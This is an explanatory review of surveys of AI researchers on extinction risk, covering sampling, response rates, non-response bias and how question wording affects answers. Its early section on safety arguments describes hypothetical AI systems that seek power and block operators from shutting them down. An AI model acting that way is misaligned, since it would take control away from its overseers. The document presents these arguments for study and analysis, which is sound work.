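# Surveys of AI Researchers on Risk and on the Aims of Their Field, and Whether Researchers Know the Safety Arguments

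## The surveys and the safety arguments they ask about

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect their opinions on when machines will match human workers, how likely a catastrophe is, which dangers deserve concern and what the field should work on. Around 2009, these surveys covered a few dozen people at specialist conferences. The largest so far, from 2023 and 2024, had thousands of respondents each.

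Two of the best-known results seem to clash. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) put an open question to AI researchers: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or does it irreversible harm, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

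The surveys' methods explain the difference. Grace and colleagues counted everyone whose estimate reached a threshold, while O'Donovan and colleagues counted only the people who put this danger ahead of every other. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but worried more about disinformation, which is already here, the first method would yield 100% and the second 0%. The two teams also invited different people, and only a minority replied (15% in 2023, 7.6% in 2024). Answers also depend on what respondents understand the danger to be, and that understanding depends on a handful of arguments from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm.

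### The arguments behind the questions

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys read a version of it by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 summed up the problem with very capable systems as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then judged how important and how hard the problem is, and how valuable it is to work on it today. Russell argues that any written objective leaves out some of the things people care about, and that a strong optimiser will sacrifice an omitted thing if doing so raises its score even slightly. For example, a scheduling system whose only objective is to shorten delivery times from a warehouse will cut breaks, crowd the loading bay and run the forklifts too fast, because none of that lowers its score. A manager could forbid the few shortcuts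 a weak system would find, but the worry is that a strong system would find shortcuts nobody has thought to forbid.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a port would both get further with more computing power, more money and no interruptions, so a capable planner would seek these things whatever its final goal. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, calls the idea fundamental to AI safety and gives self-preservation as the example. The claim is about capable systems, meaning those that plan over long periods and can act outside a narrow task. A chess program does not hoard computing power, because it can only make chess moves. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested opinion on the claim by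 asking how likely it was that some leading systems of 2043 would "take actions to attain power".

The off-switch problem applies the same reasoning to the obvious remedy, which is shutting the system down. A system with the goal of earning a 10% return on a fund by December will miss its target if its operators shut it down in June, so a plan that stops them scores better than one that lets them. This is true even if the system has no fear of death or any other feeling. Designers could add a reward for shutdown, but if they make it too large, the highest-scoring plan is to provoke a shutdown. They need a system that leaves the decision to people and doesn't try to cause or prevent shutdown.

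Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Developers train systems partly on human ratings, which works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. A programmer can check a page of code but not half a million lines in a few days, so code that only looks right would get the same approval as code that is right. One proposal is to have a second AI system search for flaws, so that a person has to judge only the disputed passages. Researchers don't yet know whether this works when both systems are better programmers than the judge, and that open question is why the term appears in surveys about safety.

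The intelligence explosion is the idea that AI which can do AI research would speed up its own improvement. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe it as a chain in which people build a machine at roughly their own level, that machine builds a better one, and so on. The AI Impacts questionnaire gives a more exact description, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and a feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent chose "even chance" when asked whether this argument was broadly correct.

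People disagree about whether AI research would speed up faster than it gets harder. Suppose the first generation of such a system takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research twice as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the development times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never passes 24 months. If each generation instead needs twice as much research as the one before, because the easy improvements have already been made, every generation takes 12 months and there is no explosion. In general, the time per generation is multiplied at each step by *d/s*, where *d* is the growth in difficulty and *s* the gain in speed, and an explosion requires this ratio to stay below one. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could raise it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas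 and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

These arguments support one another, but a person can accept some and reject the rest. Someone who thinks *d* will outrun *s* can still believe that a slowly improving system will end up with the wrong objective. Someone else may expect very fast progress and think alignment will be easy. A single probability of catastrophe does not show which of these views it is based on.

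### The standard objections

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the main safety arguments to them and recorded their replies. Field later transcribed 42 of these interviews, extracted the objections with the help of a language model, and turned the leading ones into statements for survey respondents to accept or reject. Three of these objections come up repeatedly.

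The first is that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". On this view, a translation program has no goals, and a more powerful program would still only carry out the instructions of the people who run it.

Others hold that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On this view, AI systems run on hardware that people own and power, so operators can shut down even a badly built one.

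The third objection is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". On this view, work on it now would be wasted, because nobody knows what such systems will look like, and would distract from harms AI already causes.

The tool objection matters most of the three. If it holds, instrumental convergence does not apply and the off switch works as expected. If it fails, the second objection needs its own defence, because the off-switch argument is about systems with goals. A person can accept every step of the safety case and still raise the third objection, that the case is premature. Answers on this point go out of date because they depend on how far off advanced AI seems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the companies believe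 they could be close to automating AI research. Researchers who were asked in 2022 or 2024 how far off advanced AI was gave their answers before that statement.

### Two definitions and three kinds of question

Forecasting questions in these surveys usually ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Müller and Bostrom coined the term for their poll because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were already associated with particular camps, and they feared those terms would put some respondents off. They defined HLMI as able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, but later conceded that "most" could mean either most of the professions that exist or the ones in which most people work. Grace and colleagues kept the name but used a much more demanding definition in the AI Impacts surveys, where HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can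 accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition excludes tasks for which being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and requires only that such machines be feasible, not that anyone adopt them.

A machine that matched the average accountant, teacher and lawyer but fell short of the best surgeons could therefore count as HLMI under the 2012 definition but not the 2023 one. Comparisons of the two polls' forecast dates should allow for this difference. Other surveys used different definitions or none. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable and deliberately left the term undefined, on the grounds that it is contested, so each respondent answered according to their own idea of AGI.

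P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field cites estimates that run from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Part of such a gap can come from different definitions of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the word may mean an existential catastrophe, extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and that people can lose power permanently without dying out. Estimates also depend on the time period and on what the question assumes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds HLMI this century and a 10% chance of catastrophe if someone does. She should answer 10% if asked to assume that HLMI will exist, and 6% if asked about the century as a whole without that assumption (leaving aside catastrophes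 from lesser systems). The AI Impacts surveys include both types of question.

P(doom) is a forecast. Forecasts give a date or a probability, and events could in principle prove them right or wrong. The UCL question about the one thing that worries people most requires a ranking. Respondents weigh likelihood, severity, nearness and perhaps their own sense of responsibility, but report only their top worry. The question from Grace and colleagues about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to its current priority, calls for a judgement of what ought to be done. The answer depends on the respondent's values and on how much he or she thinks society is already doing.

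A researcher's answers can seem inconsistent when they are not, because her estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't determine what worries her most or how much safety research she wants. The researcher with the 10% estimate might worry most about job losses, because she thinks they are nearly certain and close at hand, and still want much more safety research because she finds a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable. A colleague with a 30% estimate might want no more safety research because they have concluded that it achieves nothing.

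Some questions fall between these types. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents to rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and a respondent could rate all eleven as deserving extreme concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers do not show whether respondents thought a scenario was especially likely or especially disastrous.

Researchers disagree about what these surveys should ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. Grace and colleagues partly agree, conceding that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. They reply that people who know the technology and have watched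 it develop are still among the best placed to guess. The objection to closed questions is partly fair, but an open question that allows only one answer also misses information, because it doesn't record a danger that many people rank second.

### From conference polls to 2026

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on topics including the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Polls then rarely covered the subject for more than thirty years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% of the participants answered "never".

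In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel polled a much friendlier group, 21 participants at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence, most of them active in AI research. The poll appeared in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and the full results followed in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). It asked when AI would pass a Turing test (converse well enough to be taken for a human), do the schoolwork of a third-grader, produce Nobel-quality science and go beyond the human level. It also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four of the 21 put the chance above 60% in all three cases. The poll doesn't measure opinion in the wider field, because it had so few respondents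 and all of them had chosen to attend a conference on this subject.

A 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had 35 respondents, again from a single conference. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group, drawn from two conferences, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked in sequence when HLMI would exist, how soon machines far better than people would follow, and whether the long-run result would be good or bad. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that the far better machines would follow within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance that they would follow within thirty. Later surveys have kept much of this sequence.

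The AI Impacts series, which began in 2016, surveyed a different population from earlier surveys. It invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they were interested in the long-term future, and it repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023. Other teams surveyed similar groups for other purposes. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in 2019, and a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, included a statement about catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The 2024 UCL survey asked about attitudes, responsibilities and worries rather than forecasts. Field's survey, posted in 2025, asked whether experts had heard of the ideas that the risk questions presuppose.

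| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | March 2009 | Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence | 21 | When will AI reach four milestones? |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conferences, a Greek AI association, 100 most-cited authors | 170 | When will HLMI exist, and what will follow? |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 352 | When will AI outperform people? |
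| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 | How will AI progress, and who should govern it? |
| Gates interviews | March 2022 | AI researchers | About 100 | How do researchers reply to the safety arguments? |
| NLP survey | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | Where do researchers stand on the field's disputes? |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 738 | When will HLMI be feasible, and how good or bad will it be? |
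| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | The same, with new questions on specific risks |
| UCL survey | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv | 4,260 analysed | What do researchers think of AI's risks, benefits and governance? |
| Field survey | Posted 2025 | Mostly conference authors, with some students and safety researchers | 111 | Do experts know the safety concepts, and do they accept the objections? |
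| Interviews by Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Leading researchers at companies and universities | 25 | What happens if AI automates AI research? |

Since 2025, a standing panel has provided more frequent results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces its monthly surveys, which ask computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and the general public the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the original wave of summer 2025. Such a panel tracks changes of mind better than one-off surveys of different people, though its experts are a broader group than AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April of that year, still relied on the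 AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 for AI researchers' forecasts.

In 2026 attention has moved towards automated AI research and whether to slow it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 people asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The petition had no sampling frame (a list of people to invite), so the number of signatories does not show what share of the workforce agrees. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Their answers concern what should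 be done and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

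## Who is asked and who answers

AI researchers have no register like the ones most countries keep of licensed doctors, so each survey team has to decide who counts as an AI researcher and build its own list. The team then writes to the people on the list, collects the replies and decides whether to adjust the results. Researchers drop out at every step, and the published percentages describe the ones who are left.

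### Building a list

Almost every team defines an AI researcher as someone who has published on AI, so the choice of publications determines who can be surveyed. The AI Impacts surveys use selective lists. In 2022 Grace and colleagues listed people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They wrote to a random half of the list, because another survey team had the other half. For 2023 they listed everyone who had published in 2022 at either conference, at three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the about 21,800 people on this list.

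O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much broader group. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because people in companies and government use it too. The papers came from four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) and had 165,226 different authors. The team wrote to 99,516 of them, picked at random. Such a list includes a chemist who once applied an AI tool and a sociologist who studies AI companies. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 said it did not involve AI at all.

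Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found researchers through Web of Science, an index of published research, and wrote only to corresponding authors, the people a paper lists as its contacts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relied less on publishing. Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024, including NeurIPS, two conferences on AI ethics, a healthcare summit and several trade events, and kept only people living in the United States. A US-based product manager who spoke at the AI Summit New York could therefore count as an expert.

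The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its own community and got 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Respondents could choose which themes to answer, and only 36%, about 170 people, answered the questions summarised in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Field required even less expertise, accepting anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or one year of professional experience.

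### Inviting people and counting the replies

In their 2023 invitation, Grace and colleagues said as little as they could about the topic, describing it as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. They announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. They first tested the payment by offering it to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone.

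Pew reached the same conclusion about money but made the opposite choice on wording. Its first 600 invitations, in August 2024, produced very few completed interviews. Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic, tested a $25 gift card on 400 people and then offered the card to all. Emphasising the topic probably brings in more replies than a vague invitation, but the extra replies will tend to come from people who care about the topic, which makes the group more slanted. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and sent two reminders.

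A response rate depends on what the team counts as a response. Of the 99,516 people the UCL team invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%, the rate O'Donovan and colleagues report) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%). The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%), because it required both a completed survey and a click on the consent form. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the series, contrasts a UCL rate of 4% with 15% for her own 2023 survey. These rates aren't directly comparable, because her 15% is everyone who answered at least one question (2,778) divided by the 18,459 addresses that worked. If both teams count only people who finished, and divide by every address they wrote to, the rates are 13.2% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. This reduces AI Impacts' lead from about three and a half times UCL's rate to about two and a half times.

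The 2022 AI Impacts survey has a higher published response rate, 17%, than the 2023 survey, but only 73% of its respondents reached the end, compared with 95% in 2023. As a result, about 12% of the people contacted in 2022 finished the survey, compared with about 14% in 2023.

The table includes two older surveys whose figures Grace and colleagues report. The numbers marked "about" are worked back from the published rates.

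| Survey | Sampling frame | Invited | Respondents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| NLP survey, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Half of the authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
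| UCL survey, 2024 | Authors in four arXiv categories, 2020–24 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% (7.6% started) |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 conferences, US only | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Corresponding authors in Web of Science | About 29,000 | 2,352 | 8% |

### Why nobody weights the results

Pollsters who survey the general public also get few replies, but they can partly correct for this. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a standing panel in the same month it began surveying experts. Of the panel members it approached, 91% took part, but the response rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts people who refused to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers, so if young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, each young man's answer counts for more.

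Weighting survey results requires a reliable description of the whole population, and none exists for AI researchers. Pew Research Center therefore left its expert results unweighted. In Pew's *Q&A* on the study, senior researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the answers represent only the experts who responded. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for its 1,013 experts, but this covers only random sampling error, not the bias that would result if sceptics were less likely to respond.

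### How far the missing answers could move a result

Suppose a team wants to know what share *P* of everyone on its list holds some view. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold the view, and *s*′ the share among everyone else. Then

*P* = *r*·*s* + (1 − *r*)·*s*′

The survey measures the response rate *r* and the share *s* of respondents who hold a view, but not the share *s*′ of nonrespondents who hold it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), such as human extinction. With a response rate of 15%, these respondents make up 0.15 × 0.38 = 0.057, or 5.7%, of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 5.7%, if no nonrespondents hold this view, to 5.7 + 85 = 90.7%, if all of them do.

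The distance between these bounds is 1 − *r* for any question. It is 85 points for AI Impacts and about 96 for the UCL survey, so neither team can guarantee much from its numbers alone. A larger sample at the same response rate would not narrow the bounds. It would reduce only the ordinary margin of error, which is already under two points for the 38% because that figure comes from about 2,700 answers.

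Nobody thinks the extremes are likely. A more realistic worry is that people who ignored the invitation are half as likely to hold the view, so that *s*′ is 19%. The true share is then 5.7 + 0.85 × 19 = 21.9%. If they are instead half again as likely to hold it (57%), the true share is 54.2%. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

*s* − *P* = (1 − *r*)·(*s* − *s*′)

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey's results if the people who don't respond think like those who do. If the two groups differ, a survey with a 15% response rate gives an average that is off from the average for everyone invited by 85% of the difference between the groups. At a 30% response rate, it would still be off by 70% of the difference, so finding out how the groups differ is more useful than modestly raising the response rate.

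By the same formula, fewer than 10% of the researchers on the AI Impacts list would hold the view only if *s*′ were below about 5%. Respondents would then be more than seven times as likely to hold it as non-respondents. A bias that large is possible in a poll that spreads through an activist mailing list, but it is much less plausible in a paid survey with a vague invitation. The claim that a substantial minority of the researchers on the list saw a serious risk in 2023 therefore looks safe, though the exact figure of 38% does not.

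### What the non-response checks can rule out

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They used public information to work out each person's gender, region, employer, citations and the year they started a PhD. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

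They then found that answers mostly did not differ by these traits. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about one in ten of either group. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They were about 39% of those who answered that question. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share to about 46% and bring the average forecast forward by less than a year.

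Such a comparison can rule out distortion that works through the traits the team measured, but it can't detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents who share those traits. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 academics and 1,000 industry researchers, and 200 in each group are worried about AI. If 30% of the worried people reply but only 11.25% of the others do, each group returns 60 worried answers and 90 unworried ones. Both groups then have a response rate of 15%, so a comparison by employer reveals no problem. Yet the survey reports that 40% of researchers are worried when 20% are.

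AI Impacts has some evidence on this harder problem. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an option described in the questionnaire as having a particular interest in the subject. If all of them belonged to the 38%, removing them would still leave 31% of the remaining respondents. Respondents who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as respondents as a whole. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so the overall median was not the result of especially worried researchers choosing to respond.

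Sceptics may have stayed away from the survey. In 2023, 492 people opened it and left without answering anything. If none of them would have given a 10% chance, the 38% falls to about 32%. Those who never opened it are harder to assess. The invitation included the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so some recipients could have guessed what the survey would ask. Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on replies, though she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 she sent non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Some non-respondents therefore had this motive, but twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands can't show how common it is.

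O'Donovan and colleagues report no such comparison and say some self-selection is likely. Their invitees could have stayed away for the opposite reason. A researcher who thinks talk of AI's social risks is overblown may skip an unpaid survey from a department that studies science and society. So may one who thinks such a department will ignore the risk of extinction.

### Funders and missing venues

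Early in 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main objections to the AI Impacts survey, including one about its funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the chief threats to humanity's survival. The published survey paper lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the project. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with effective altruism's focus on existential risk.

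Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ she adds that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, and she finds it odd to suppose that a team would spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

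Her argument about motives won't persuade a determined critic, but other evidence bears on the charge. The team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymised data, so anyone can check the calculations. A funder's outlook could more plausibly have influenced which questions were asked. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read them and declined to take part because he thought many were slanted towards the views of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it, so the 2,778 respondents do include people who dislike the survey.

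Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to how the 2023 survey chose whom to ask. It had added four venues but still left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Grace and colleagues can show that the venues they did add made little difference. Of the people who opened the survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their expected date for HLMI differed from that of the other respondents by about three months, and AI Impacts found that the two groups gave similar answers on existential risk. The largest gap, about six years, was in the expected date when machines could do every occupation, which respondents as a whole put 93 years away.

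But all the added venues publish mainly technical work, so the comparison doesn't cover researchers in AI ethics. Their effect on the total would depend on how many there are. If the two ethics conferences added 1,500 names to the 21,800, none of them gave a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and everyone else answered as the respondents did, the 38% would fall to about 36%. Leaving them out therefore matters little for the overall figure. It matters more if someone presents the survey as the opinion of everyone who studies AI, since the survey misses most of the people who specialise in the harms AI is already causing. Pew's survey included both ethics conferences.

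Mitchell ignored her invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers. She suspected that busy senior people do the same and that the survey leans towards juniors. The response rates by citation count show she was right, but the answers barely varied with citation count. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 56% of those with 10,000 or more. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their current field.

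### Language, region and employer

All of these sampling frames favour people who publish in English. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, to authors whose papers were in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union. Researchers in low- and middle-income countries made up 17%, mostly in China or India. China's share looks low, given that its laboratories now release the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

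AI Impacts instead recorded where people took their first degree. Among those who answered the HLMI question and gave a region, 39% had studied in Asia, 31% in Europe and 26% in North America. Many of those who studied in Asia may now work elsewhere, so these figures can't be compared directly with UCL's. Region is one of the few characteristics by which the risk answers differed. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% for graduates of Asian universities and 5% for graduates of European and North American universities. People from Asia were also less likely to reply, so the results probably show slightly less concern than a fully representative survey of the same list would have.

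University staff dominate nearly all the samples. They are 77% of the UCL respondents, and 67% of AAAI's respondents gave academia as their main affiliation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% in both academia and industry, which suggests that the shortage of industry respondents did little to distort the result. But the industry respondents had all published at a leading venue within the past year. A list drawn up this way leaves out people who train models at companies that keep their methods secret. The formula above cannot correct for their absence, because *P* covers only people on the list. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies take over more of the research and have more reason to keep it private.

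### How the answer moves with the population

The differences are far larger when the people surveyed work on AI risk. In February 2026, attendees at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for such an outcome from AI within a hundred years was 5%.

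Part of the gap may exist because the summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war, and because AI had advanced a great deal in the two and a half years between the surveys. Selection must account for much of the rest. People who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it, and even fewer are invited to a summit about it. Adding all 59 to the 2023 survey would barely have moved its median, because they would have made up only 2% of the respondents.

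A 2021 survey shows the same pattern, and also shows why a high response rate does not guarantee a representative sample. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He got 44 replies, or 38%, a higher rate than in any of the large surveys. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and the median was 30% for the same outcome because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Both outcomes are broader than extinction, since a future can be pleasant and still fall far short of what was possible.

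The 38% measures only how well Bensinger covered his own list. It is approximate because colleagues passed the survey on and he had to estimate how many suitable people received it. He also checked whether his own institute, MIRI, was over-represented. Its staff were about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a difference of roughly one person.

Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the chance of such a loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Of the 19 such researchers who responded, 11 (58%) did.

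## Asking for the probability of catastrophe

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated the chance of catastrophe twice, first in a question about every way that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might turn out and then in one about human extinction. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the second question and gave each respondent one at random, to learn how much the wording mattered. The "5%" that newspapers quoted is the median estimate for catastrophe on the first question and on two of the three versions of the second.

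### The wording and the results

For the first question, respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and judge its overall effect on humanity "in the long run". They divided 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with "human extinction" as the example. The three in between were good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance.

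This question goes back to 2016. The team added explicit questions about extinction in 2022 because the "extremely bad" wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* A respondent might have used that category for a permanent world dictatorship, for example. Each explicit question begins "What probability do you put on" and names the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of the 2023 respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this outcome. A quarter gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The other quarter had the first wording with "within the next 100 years" added.

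The table gives the results from Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Median and mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 5% and 14% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any AI cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 5% and 15.7% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 10% and 20.5% |
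| The same, any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | Not asked |

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, respondents asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked about AI in general. A gap as large as the one between the 2023 means would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. Naming a cause may make extinction easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control advanced AI, which would justify a higher number.

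The hundred-year limit made little difference, and the gap between 14.4% and 16.2% is small enough to be chance. Either respondents expected most of the danger to fall within the century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. In its FAQ, AI Impacts treats all three versions as evidence that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome of this kind from any AI cause at any date. Anyone who gives 5% to extinction within a hundred years, or to extinction through loss of control, must give at least 5% to extinction from any AI cause at any time. The reasoning is sound for people whose answers are consistent, though the loss-of-control result suggests that not everyone's would have been.

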